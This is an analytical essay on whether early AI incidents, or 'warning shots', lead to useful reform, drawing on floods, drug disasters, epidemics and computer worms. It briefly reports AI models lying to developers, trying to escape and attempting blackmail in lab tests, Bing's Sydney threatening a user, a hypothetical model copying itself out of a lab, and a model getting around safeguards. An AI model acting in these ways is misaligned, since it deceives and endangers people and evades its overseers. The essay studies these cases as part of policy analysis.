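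Two of the criteria also conflict, because if an event surprises everybody, nobody will have drafted a response to it. The event most favorable to reform is probably one that surprises the public and politicians but not the specialists, as a large earthquake does.

### The 2022 argument about an AI disaster

People interested in AI safety argued about these questions before ChatGPT was released. In 2022 a common view was that COVID had shown governments would ignore an AI disaster, because the pandemic killed millions and they still did little to prevent the next one.

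lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, rejected this comparison. Writing on LessWrong in June under that pseudonym, lc argued that people respond differently when they can blame an industry. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did not conclusively kill anyone, yet in lc's view the regulation that followed made new American reactors uneconomic. If the public could pin millions of deaths on a large technology company, politicians would compete to punish it. They might do many foolish things as well, as they did after the 2001 attacks, but AI research would come close to stopping.

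Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than lc suggests, because American orders for reactors had collapsed before the accident. Commenters said nuclear power also differs from a pandemic because a country can make its own reactors safer without anyone else's agreement, and because the anti-nuclear movement was already well organised. One commenter agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation but expected small ones to come first and change little.

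Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought lc's title was too confident. He expected a warning shot to rescue a society only if that society was already close to handling AI well. The most useful warning shot he could imagine was a large accident with a much simpler AI, 20 to 40 years before anyone could build a system as capable as a human. Such an accident might make the subject respectable and slow progress by perhaps five years. He did not expect to get that much time.

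Soares gave a sceptical answer in a separate October post, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. He had advised people to treat COVID as a practice run for AI by trying to ban "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. This should have been far easier than restraining AI, because only a few researchers did such work, governments often paid for it, and no large industry depended on it. Despite what he called a "valiant effort", advocates had achieved "approximately nothing".

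He considered two replies. AI may need only modest help from governments, or sensible advisers may be more senior by the next crisis. He had some sympathy for the second but doubted that even senior advisers would make much difference.

Other commenters offered counterexamples, including the work to fix computers before the year 2000 and the American programme that secured Soviet nuclear weapons. One who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain said it had been easy to influence. Another pointed out that the Biden administration had proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness and that Congress dropped it, apparently because too few voters were asking for it.

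The five steps explain much of the disagreement. After Three Mile Island, people knew which plant had failed, a regulator already existed, and a movement was demanding action. After COVID, people could not agree on the cause, and those who wanted a ban had little support. Soares's example of COVID shows that a huge death toll cannot make up for missing steps, but he drew too general a conclusion from that one failure, because an AI disaster could resemble either case.

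By August 2025, If Anyone Builds It, the website for Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, took a slightly different position. It noted that AI models in laboratory tests had lied to their developers, tried to escape and attempted blackmail, and that most of the world had shown little concern. But it also accepted that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people inside governments were ready to take the opportunity.

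The gain-of-function test has also become less clear-cut. In May 2025 President Trump restricted federal funding for such research, but this came five years after the pandemic began, and other countries made no coordinated effort to stop the research. In June 2026 Soares welcomed the withdrawal of Anthropic's models as proof that governments can act suddenly. By then the debate had moved from whether governments would respond to whether they would respond usefully.

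### Two incidents that led to rules

AI incidents have already led to laws where the harm was easy to understand. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company in October. In January 2025, a California senator introduced SB 243, a bill to regulate "companion" chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner.

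The bill was close to a final vote in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, about twenty months after Setzer's death and a year after his mother's lawsuit, but only seven weeks after the Raine lawsuit. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine.

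The second lawsuit probably helped, but it could not have produced a law in seven weeks without a bill that legislators had already debated. It was also not enough to get a stricter bill enacted, one that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether. Technology companies lobbied hard against that bill, and Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, saying it could amount to a complete ban.

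Britain acted faster after a different scandal. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women, and sometimes of children, into sexualised images. In June 2025 Parliament had made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but the government had not yet brought the offence into force. On 12 January 2026 ministers promised to do so, and the offence took effect on 6 February, about six weeks after the surge in images began.

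Both incidents passed the early steps easily. The victims were identifiable, screenshots showed what the chatbot had done, and it was clear which company ran it. Child-protection and women's groups had campaigned against similar harms for years. The British rule came sooner mainly because Parliament had finished its work before the scandal.

These cases are good evidence that AI incidents can lead to reform within two years. They are much weaker evidence that reform would follow an incident without a familiar kind of victim. If a model tried to copy itself out of a laboratory, for example, no family would be grieving, and most legislators would have to take an expert's word for why it mattered.

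### Whether a crash would open a window

Some campaigners have instead hoped for a financial crash in AI, which they see as one of the best chances to restrict the technology. They argue that executives would be busy saving their companies and would lose political influence, while journalists would turn against an industry they had praised. Environmentalists, artists, badly treated workers and people worried about deepfakes could then unite behind limits on computing power, rules against taking data without permission, and stronger liability for harmful products.

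The coalition is the most convincing part of the argument. These groups already exist, and each has its own reason to restrict AI companies, so they do not need to agree about superintelligence. Limits on computing power would also sacrifice less when nobody could afford to build more data centres.

However, a crash would mislead people about the cause by suggesting that investors had paid too much for AI, and the obvious response would be to protect investors. In June 2002, after the dot-com crash, WorldCom admitted that it had hidden billions of dollars in costs. Five weeks later, President Bush signed a law that tightened company accounting, based on bills already before Congress. The crash brought no comparable limits on the technology.

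Supporters of the crash argument concede part of this point. After a crash, the public might stop believing that AI could match human abilities, which would make it harder to regulate the risks of such systems. Governments might also want to rescue the industry to save jobs or stay ahead of China. A weakened developer would then gain influence, because officials would be asking what it needed.

It is also doubtful that the restrictions would last. Congress tightened bank regulation after the 2008 crisis and eased some of it in 2018, once the banks had recovered. If a limit on computing power passed because nobody needed more computers, it would not be seriously tested until investment returned. Liability rules might survive longer, because injured people and their lawyers would have a reason to defend them.

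A crash could therefore help pass reforms that already have drafts and supporters, such as data rights and product liability. It seems unlikely to lead to lasting limits on advanced AI. Some people who made the argument also warned that restricting AI would become much harder once AI companies were earning billions, as the leading ones now do.

### How timing affects the chances

Reform meets less opposition when an incident happens early. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines while only a few pharmacies use it, a government can require a pharmacist to check every answer at little cost. Ten years later, pharmacy chains that had closed half their counters would fight the same rule, and their customers would complain about the queues. The developer would also have more money for lobbying, and officials might themselves depend on its models.

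The fewer people use a technology, the fewer its failures can hurt. Most small incidents will look like ordinary problems with a new product, and the developer can plausibly promise that the next model will be better. The best time for reform would be when enough people have been harmed to demand it but too few depend on the product to block it. That time seems to have come in 2025 for children's use of chatbots, but it may never come for dangers that no early incident can reveal.

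An early incident can also happen before anyone knows what reforms to ask for. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, local business leaders played down the danger, and Birkland lists no safety law that resulted from it. But scientists founded the Seismological Society of America that year. When the Long Beach earthquake damaged schools in 1933, California had experts who could explain the damage, and the state passed two laws within months.

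Most of the benefit of the 1906 earthquake may have come from the people it brought together, who needed another 27 years and further earthquakes to get results. AI policy already has a starting point, because researchers have drafted many rules. An early AI incident that led to no law could still bring in the people who would write and defend a later one. The value of this depends on how much time passes before the more dangerous event.

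## Whether earlier disasters reduced later losses in other fields

A law passed after an incident may never prevent anything, so the argument for early incidents also needs evidence about what happens in the next disaster. AI is too new to provide much of that evidence. The histories of floods, epidemics, medicines and computer networks are long enough to include an early event, the response to it and the results when something similar or worse happened.

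### Pairs of floods and droughts

The most direct test is *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022), which compares 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts from around the world. The two events in each pair struck the same place, on average 16 years apart.

For each pair, they judged whether the second event did more or less damage than the first and how three causes of damage had changed. Hazard is how extreme the flood or drought was. Exposure is how many people and how much property were in its way. Vulnerability is how easily they were harmed, which depends on factors such as warnings and emergency services. They scored each change from −2 (a large decrease) to +2 (a large increase).

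The second event did less damage in 20 of the 45 pairs, more in 13 and about the same in 12. Vulnerability fell in 80% of the pairs, so people had usually improved their preparations. But in ten of the 20 pairs where damage fell, the second event was also milder, so some of the reduction was luck. Eight others are better evidence that preparation works, because the hazard had not changed and vulnerability had fallen in all of them.

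In the last two pairs of floods, damage fell even though the second flood was more severe. The table compares them with one pair in which the second flood was milder and another in which it was much worse.

| Place | First flood | Second flood | Severity of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta, 2007 and 2013 | €1.3 billion | €0.76 billion | Milder |
| Barcelona, 1995 and 2018 | €33.6 million | €3.5 million | Somewhat worse |
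| Danube in Germany and Austria, 2002 and 2013 | €4 billion | €2.32 billion | Somewhat worse |
| Malmö, a few years before 2014 and in 2014 | €6 million | €66 million | Much worse |

Barcelona and the Danube countries reorganised their warning and emergency services and spent heavily on flood defences. Barcelona's building works alone cost about €136 million, four times the damage of the 1995 flood. The city would recover that money only if the works prevented enough damage in several more floods or one very bad one.

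The results were much worse for events that Kreibich and colleagues call unprecedented, where the second was far more extreme than the first. The second event did more damage in six of the seven such pairs. One reason is that levees, sewers and reservoirs work only up to a limit. A levee built for a three-metre flood may prevent nearly all the damage from a flood of 2.9 metres and very little from one of four metres. It may even add to the damage, because people build houses behind it. Cape Town added a dam to its water supply after a two-year drought in 2003–2004, but the next drought lasted four years and almost emptied the reserves.

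This matters for AI because the argument for early incidents is mostly that a small event prepares people for a much larger one. The study offers the most support when the two events are similar in size. Kreibich and colleagues think that what worked in Barcelona and on the Danube could also help with unprecedented events if governments acted beforehand, but their data contain no example of this.

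The study is also better evidence that preparation reduces damage than that the first disaster caused the preparation, because it has no comparison group of places that had only the later event. Worldwide, the human toll of floods and droughts relative to the number of people exposed fell about 6.5-fold between the 1980s and the decade to 2016. Many of the places studied would therefore have become safer anyway as they grew richer and weather forecasts improved.

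### How soon people forget

Residents can forget why they wanted new sewers during the sixteen years a city might take to build them. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, measured this forgetting with records of American flood insurance. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy it. The government sets the price, which hardly changes after a flood, so a rise in sales suggests that people have become more worried about flooding.

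After a flood serious enough for the president to declare a disaster, the number of flood insurance policies per head rose by up to 9%. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years it was no longer distinguishable from zero. If people elsewhere behave similarly, most of this response would have faded before the second flood in a typical pair.

The rise in insurance purchases was just as large after less costly floods. This mildly supports the idea that a cheap incident can teach as much as an expensive one, though every flood in the data was bad enough to count as a disaster. Homeowners who had only seen a flood on local television also bought more insurance, and their increase was about a third of that in the flooded towns. They reacted equally strongly whether or not their own town had a similar history of flooding, so they had noticed the flood without working out how relevant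 it was to them.

Gallagher (2014) suggests that the decline may occur because residents forget the flood, or because they move away and newcomers may know nothing about it. Sales returned to normal faster in towns with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers are part of the explanation. Gallagher also observes that homeowners discount old floods even though detailed risk maps summarise them.

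An early incident gives people more time to prepare, but also more time to lose interest. A measure that people must renew every year is likely to lapse, while a building code stays in force until somebody repeals it. Gallagher suggests insurance that lasts several years or renews automatically, so that people who buy it soon after a flood would stay covered as their memory of the flood fades.

### From a poisonous medicine to thalidomide

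The best-known case of an early disaster preventing a larger one probably comes from American drug law. In September and October 1937, more than 100 people, many of them children, died after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. Its manufacturer, the S.E. Massengill Company, had dissolved a useful drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The company had tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety.

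The law did not require a safety test. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

The campaign for a new law began before the deaths, and a bill had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. The deaths improved the bill's chances of passing and also changed its contents. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* describes how Congress redrafted the bill after an official report on the elixir, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. A new section required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The earlier version would have improved drug law but might not have stopped thalidomide.

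Thalidomide was a sleeping pill that doctors in other countries also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 an American company, Merrell, applied to the FDA to sell it. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that it was the second application she had reviewed, and that her supervisors gave it to her because they expected it to be easy. If the FDA did nothing for sixty days, Merrell could start selling the drug.

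Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and rejected the application four times, despite persistent calls and visits from Merrell. In February 1961 she read a British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide, and she asked Merrell to prove that the drug would not harm a fetus. Merrell was on its fifth attempt when doctors in Europe and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The company then withdrew the application.

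*Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that companies had marketed thalidomide in 46 countries. About 8,000 babies worldwide were born with missing or malformed limbs. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that the FDA found 17 cases in the United States, ten of them linked to pills that Merrell had given to 1,267 doctors in a supposed trial.

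The connection with 1937 is strong, because Kelsey used a power that Congress had created in response to the elixir. She had also learned from that disaster directly as a graduate student in Chicago, where she worked on the team that identified the poison. The professor who led the team later recruited her to the FDA.

Still, the law alone would not have kept thalidomide out. A reviewer who trusted the drug's record abroad could have approved it or let the sixty days run out. The law also allowed Merrell to hand out an unapproved drug widely. Congress dealt with both weaknesses in 1962, when it required the FDA's positive approval before a drug could go on sale and regulated trials more strictly. The 1937 disaster gave officials the chance to prevent a larger one, but the outcome also depended on an unusually stubborn official in 1960.

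Other countries did not learn the same lesson. *Diethylene glycol* lists later poisonings with the same chemical in Argentina, Bangladesh, India and Nigeria, more than fifty years after an American company's use of it had revealed the danger.

### South Korea's rehearsal for COVID-19

In May 2015 a South Korean businessman came home from the Middle East with MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. He visited three hospitals before anyone suspected it. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Five patients caused 153 of the infections.

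Testing was too slow. At first the national disease agency did every test itself. When it brought in 40 hospitals on 6 June, new infections were falling, but laboratories were still working through the demand. There were no approved test kits, so hospitals had to use products intended only for research, and officials needed time to work out which were reliable.

The government then changed the rules. According to Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, it allowed unapproved test kits in a health emergency, gave the disease agency more authority and set up a permanent emergency centre. Officials first used the new system in 2016, when the Zika virus was spreading through the Americas. Park, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, report that officials needed about 60 days to approve Zika tests and prepare private laboratories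 to use them.

South Korea found its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. It asked manufacturers to submit test kits on 28 January and approved the first on 4 February. On 7 February, ten days after the request, 47 medical institutions were using approved kits, and the country could test 20,000 people a day instead of 2,000. When a large cluster appeared at a church in Daegu later that month, officials could begin testing about 9,000 of the church's members within two days.

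Park and colleagues work for the agency whose response they describe, so they have a reason to present it favourably, but the dates support their account. It also helped that the COVID-19 test used the same basic method as the Zika test, and that Korean companies could make the materials. Park and colleagues say a completely new kind of pathogen would have taken longer.

The comparison with the United States shows that the benefit of an earlier disaster depends on which lesson a country learns from it. The United States had passed its own emergency approval law in 2004, after anthrax sent through the post killed five people, and Korean experts recommended copying it. Both countries approved their first COVID-19 test on the same day, but only South Korea quickly began testing on a large scale.

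Kim attributes the difference to the events that produced the two laws. American officials wanted to get medicine to a whole city within 48 hours after the anthrax attacks, while Korean officials wanted to find infected people after MERS. Each country worked on what it had lacked in its crisis, and the United States was later quicker to authorise COVID-19 vaccines. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the first American test kits also had a faulty component, which no emergency law would have fixed.

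The 2015 MERS outbreak only partly prepared South Korea for COVID-19. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* finds that the reforms after MERS had concentrated on infections in hospitals. When COVID-19 spread through the wider population, the country needed new rules on social distancing, support for vulnerable people and human rights.

South Korea had learned less from SARS, which was also caused by a coronavirus. SARS killed hundreds of people elsewhere in Asia in 2003, but South Korea had only a handful of cases and no deaths. The government founded its disease agency the following year, but the agency's inability to test quickly enough became clear only in the deadly outbreak of 2015.

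### The Morris worm and computer security

On 2 November 1988 a self-copying program, or "worm", written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, began spreading across the internet. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* cites estimates that it reached 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5–10% of the network. The worm made so many copies of itself that some computers stopped working, but it did not destroy files.

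The worm was a nearly ideal early warning because few people depended on the internet, the damage was limited, and programmers at Berkeley published repairs for every flaw it used within about a day. Some people who needed the repairs got them late because they had disconnected their machines to stop the infection.

Coordination improved quickly. Within weeks, the CERT Coordination Center opened to help computer users respond to attacks, and other teams soon followed. According to FIRST, an association of such teams, differences in language, time zone and procedure initially made it hard for the teams to work together. They created FIRST to solve that problem, and it still exists.

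The causes of the attack received much less attention. One of the worm's methods was a buffer overflow, in which it sent a program more text than the program had set aside memory for, and the excess overwrote the program's instructions. Spafford counts hundreds of new vulnerabilities of this type in the fifteen years after the worm. In July 2001, a worm named Code Red used one to infect more than 350,000 computers in a day, about sixty times the highest estimate for the 1988 worm.

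Raw numbers make the failure look worse than it was. CERT handled 2,869 email messages in 1989 and 542,754 in 2003, according to figures reproduced by CDRinfo, but the internet grew roughly a thousandfold over that period. Code Red also infected a much smaller share of the internet than the first worm had. A typical computer may have been no less secure in 2001 than in 1988. But society depended on computers far more by then, so attacks could do more damage even if security had not worsened.

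In CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), Spafford says that companies still write software in programming languages that permit buffer overflows, and that universities still teach those languages because employers want them. He adds that organisations still put convenience before security and hide break-ins from one another. Many people did not accept security as a serious field until later worms such as Code Red.

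Unlike the drug law, the response to the worm gave nobody the power to stop a company from selling unsafe software. CERT could warn and advise, but a company that ignored the advice lost little, and one that spent an extra year making its product safe might have lost the market to a rival. The people who had learned from the worm were also soon outnumbered. Only a few thousand people worked in system administration and security in 1988, and most of those who joined the field later had never experienced the worm, just as people who move to a town after a flood never experienced the flood.

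### The 2009 influenza pandemic in Europe

An early event can also be so mild that it discredits the people who prepared for it. In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared a pandemic of a new influenza virus. European governments had planned for a much deadlier one and ordered vaccine accordingly. France ordered 94 million doses, later cancelled more than half, and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people.

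The virus killed many thousands of people worldwide, but most Europeans who caught it had an ordinary illness. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused health authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. Later that year, doctors in Finland and Sweden noticed that some children and teenagers had developed narcolepsy, a serious sleep disorder, after receiving one of the vaccines. The cases were rare, but they gave people good reason to feel that the response had done more harm than the disease.

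France had also built up a stockpile of about 1.7 billion face masks by 2009. At the start of 2020 it had little more than 100 million surgical masks for adults, and nurses and doctors soon ran short. The stockpile shrank partly because the government was trying to save money and had decided that employers should keep their own masks. The embarrassment of 2009 also contributed, since ministers had seen a predecessor ridiculed for buying too much and no minister had been punished for a shortage.

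The 2009 pandemic led to some reforms. Governments that had competed for vaccine that year agreed in 2013 on a way to buy medical supplies together. In the United States, according to Kim, the pandemic revealed a shortage of tests for new diseases, and Congress revised the emergency law in 2013. The revision did not prevent another shortage of tests in 2020.

MERS killed far fewer people in South Korea than influenza did in Europe in 2009, yet it led to better preparation. This may be because MERS was worse than Koreans had expected and made their government look complacent, while the influenza was milder than Europeans had expected and made their governments look alarmist. An early AI incident could have either effect. If experts warned of a catastrophic cyberattack and the attack only slowed websites for two days, people would find the next warning harder to believe.

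### Why the successes are easy to find

People who argue for early incidents usually cite cases like thalidomide and South Korea. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes the idea that new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals as commonplace among scholars. Such cases are real, but they are a poor guide to how often early incidents help.

Suppose 100 small disasters occur, and ten of them each lead to a reform that later prevents a large one. A historian who traces the ten reforms to their origins will find a small disaster behind every one. Few people write about the other 90 disasters, because they produced no reform to explain. The historian could accurately report that early disasters led to protection in every case studied, even though the true rate was one in ten.

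To estimate how often early disasters reduce later losses, researchers would have to list small disasters before knowing what followed, then count how many helped. They would also need places that had no early disaster for comparison. New Zealand had no serious outbreak of SARS or MERS, yet it kept COVID-19 deaths very low in the first year, helped by its isolation and an early decision to close its borders. South Korea might also have succeeded against COVID-19 without its earlier MERS outbreak, though the speed of its testing is hard to explain without that experience.

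Kreibich and colleagues come closer to a fair count because they include pairs in which the second event did more damage. But their data cover only places that had two notable events. If a city's new defences worked so well that nobody remarked on the next storm, the city may be missing, and its absence would make learning look less successful than it was. The data also omit cities that spent heavily and never had another flood. Including them would make preparation look more expensive.

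Successful prevention is often hard to see. The 1938 drug law may have kept dozens of dangerous medicines off the market because companies tested them, found problems and never applied, and those cases would have drawn little attention. The bias towards remembered successes is therefore real, but it doesn't show that early disasters rarely help. The flood pairs suggest that they often help a little but seldom prepare people for something far worse.

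### What the successful cases shared, and how far AI does

The four histories differ in what the early event left behind.

| Early event | What remained | Later event | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | A legal duty to show that new drugs are safe | Thalidomide application, 1960 | 23 years | The US avoided nearly all the harm |
| MERS, 2015 | Emergency approval of tests and a practised network of laboratories | COVID-19, 2020 | Under 5 years | Large-scale testing 18 days after the first case |
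| Morris worm, 1988 | Teams that could advise but not compel | Code Red, 2001 | 13 years | Many more machines infected through the same type of flaw |
| Influenza, 2009 | Joint purchasing, but also distrust | COVID-19, 2020 | 11 years | France ran short of masks |

In the two successes, the later event was similar enough for the earlier reform to apply, though the similarity did not have to be close. Thalidomide was chemically unrelated to the elixir and harmed people in a different way, but in both cases a company wanted to sell a drug without good evidence that it was safe. After the elixir, Congress had required companies to provide safety evidence for every new drug, rather than only banning diethylene glycol. Similarly, South Korea had built a way to approve tests for any new virus.

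In AI, this condition holds best for setbacks. A firm that arranges a second supplier after a three-day outage will be better prepared for a three-week one, provided that the second supplier has enough capacity. The condition holds less well for harm, because AI systems change so much. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the June shutdown blocks one particular way around Fable's safeguards, but like a levee of unknown height, it may do little against a more capable model that finds its own way. A duty to test every new model for dangerous abilities would be more like the drug law, though it would still depend on testers knowing what to look for.

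Each success also needed an institution that lasted until the later event and had the power to act. The FDA met both conditions, and Kelsey's superiors supported her when Merrell complained. CERT lasted but lacked that power. American AI policy currently has the opposite weakness. The government can remove a model within hours, but a new administration could drop the informal review process as easily as the Bush administration dropped Project Impact. California's law on companion chatbots is more durable, but it covers only a narrow danger.

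Rapid growth will also weaken AI institutions' memory of incidents. If a developer doubles its staff every year, then three years after an incident, seven out of eight employees will have joined since it happened, even if nobody leaves. Written rules and regular exercises can preserve some of what the earlier employees learned, just as South Korea's Zika response helped preserve what its laboratories had learned.

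The last condition is enough lead time, and how much is enough depends on how much remains to be done. Less than five years was enough for South Korea because the changes were modest and it had a rehearsal in the second year. People working in computer security had thirteen years before Code Red and did not use them well. With AI the time may be much shorter. Anthropic and OpenAI together introduced at least three important new models between early June and late July 2026. A company can arrange a backup supplier in a few months, but the first emergency approvals under South Korea's new rules came fifteen months after MERS arrived. The American drug bill had spent years in Congress before the elixir deaths. If a much more dangerous AI system arrives within two years of the first serious warning, the reforms most likely to be working by then are those begun before the warning.

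## How an early incident can leave society worse placed

The mild influenza pandemic of 2009 probably left France worse prepared for COVID-19, because ministers came away afraid of buying too many masks. An early AI incident could also leave society worse prepared. It could persuade people that the danger is small, teach them the wrong lesson or frighten them into giving up something useful. It could also put a less careful developer in the lead, or make people less willing to give warnings or believe them.

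### Near misses that reassure people

People tend to treat a lucky escape as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a mission. Depending on the version of the story, the mission succeeded, failed, or was saved only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and the manager whose mission failed significantly lower. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, even though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

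Some reassurance can be reasonable. Suppose engineers do not know whether a certain fault causes a disaster half the time or one time in ten, and think the two equally likely. Their overall estimate is 30%. If the fault then occurs once without harm, the worse possibility becomes less likely, and their estimate should fall to about 24%. But if they already know from long experience that the true figure is one in ten, another harmless fault should not reassure them.

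Nobody has observed AI systems for long enough to know how often misbehavior causes a disaster, so a harmless failure is some evidence of safety. But that evidence applies only to systems of similar ability, and the next model may be able to do much more.

Expertise does not seem to prevent the error. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a 2011 study of the general public and of specialists in risk and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss in the study's scenarios chose less flood insurance than others, and sometimes none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

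Most of these choices were hypothetical, and the evidence from real disasters is less clear. Hurricane Dorian threatened Florida in 2019 and then turned away. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2024), de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 residents as the storm approached and 255 of them again some months later. Their average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4, but other measures, such as their estimate of the chance of a flood, did not change significantly. People naturally worry less once a storm has gone, and without a survey from before Dorian, nobody can tell whether the near miss left residents less worried than they were before the storm threatened.

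*Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* cites a study of California's 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake that comes closer to showing the effect outside a laboratory. Residents who had suffered little damage in the earthquake tended to expect little harm from the aftershocks officials were warning about.

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks if they saw the event as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. This was true of decisions about hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Visible damage seems to make complacency less likely. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015)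 found that people became more optimistic and less likely to protect themselves after hearing about a near miss with no bad consequences, but not after hearing about one with obvious bad consequences.

### Sydney and the PHP flaws

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted people, insisted that the year was 2022 and made threats. After a student named Marvin von Hagen published its hidden instructions, it wrote to him, "My rules are more important than not harming you", as Stratechery reported. Microsoft soon limited each conversation to five questions, which made such replies much rarer.

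Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues from this case that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing very bad happens in a warning shot, so anyone who doubts the danger can call it a minor bug. A weak system's threats will also look clumsy or even endearing, like a small child's. People made jokes and songs about Sydney, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". By then similar behaviour from another model would hardly have been news. If a researcher had to work hard to elicit it, critics would say the researcher had caused it.

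People had good reason to laugh, because Sydney could not carry out its threats. It would be a mistake to keep laughing at a later model that can send emails, spend money and run programs. Gwern's account also leaves out the people who did take notice. In March 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking developers to pause their largest experiments for six months, although GPT-4, a stronger model released that month, probably mattered more to them than Sydney did.

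A more recent near miss involved PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI's and Google's models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before the sites were repaired. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass attacks.

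This record has two possible explanations. Maintainers and website owners may have responded so well that attackers had little left to attack, in which case the alarm was justified and the precautions worked, or few capable attackers may have tried and the websites were lucky. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how many sites were still vulnerable when the first attacks came. Someone who skips that question and remembers only that nothing much happened may repair the next flaw more slowly.

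Organisations can resist this kind of complacency. ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research in which NASA recognised more of its near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they emphasised a project's importance. People who suffer real losses usually become more worried. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* found that residents of the American Gulf Coast rated their personal risk from storms about 3.8% higher for each bad experience, such as damage to their home. False reassurance is therefore mainly a danger of incidents that do almost no harm, which are the ones that supporters of early incidents would most like to have.

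### Fear without understanding

An incident can frighten people and still lead them to do the wrong thing. Rob Bensinger argued in 2022 that society would have to get many things right to handle advanced AI well, and that a disaster might change only one of them, how afraid people are. People who are scared and rushed reason badly about complicated problems. A bad first response might also last, because rules and habits can be hard to undo even after people understand the problem better.

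Bensinger also argued more generally that a large random change will usually do harm, because the world can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right. If a good outcome depends on ten conditions, a shock might fix one or two, but it is more likely to upset conditions already in place.

The argument that a shock could make policy worse depends on how good the existing policies are. In 2022, few governments had any policy on advanced AI that a shock could have spoiled. Responses to disasters also aren't random. After the elixir sulfanilamide deaths of 1937, Congress passed a better version of a bill it had been considering for years.

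Bensinger also gave some probabilities, which he called very unreliable. He put the chance of an AI warning shot at 12%. By this he meant an event in which people widely believed that AI had caused great destruction, about as sudden as the attacks of September 2001 and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly. He saw a 6% chance of one more than six years before AI either destroyed or saved the world, and a 10% chance of one in the last six years. (These add up to more than 12% because both could happen.)

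He then imagined a world in which human-level AI would arrive in 2050 with a 1% chance of a good outcome. He estimated that a warning shot in 2023 would have an 85% chance of having no major effect, a 12% chance of making the situation a lot worse, and a 3% chance of making it a lot better. A major effect was therefore four times as likely to be bad as good.

These numbers do not show that the warning shot would do harm on balance, because someone with a 1% chance of success has very little to lose. Suppose that "a lot worse" means the chance falls to zero. The warning shot breaks even if "a lot better" means the chance rises to 5%:

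*(0.85 × 1%) + (0.12 × 0%) + (0.03 × 5%) = 1%*

If the good case raised the chance to 10%, the warning shot would help on average. But if the chance of success starts at 50%, the bad case halves it and the good case makes success certain, the average falls to 48.5%. So someone who thinks things are going fairly well has more reason to fear a shock than someone who has nearly given up. Bensinger accepted that people in a desperate position might have to gamble, but did not think they should expect a good reaction.

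### Lessons that fit only the last incident

Even a sensible response can make a different danger worse. After hijackers seized four planes in September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep attackers out. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight used one to lock out the captain and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may well have prevented more deaths than they contributed to, but they also made it harder to stop an attacker who was already in the cockpit.

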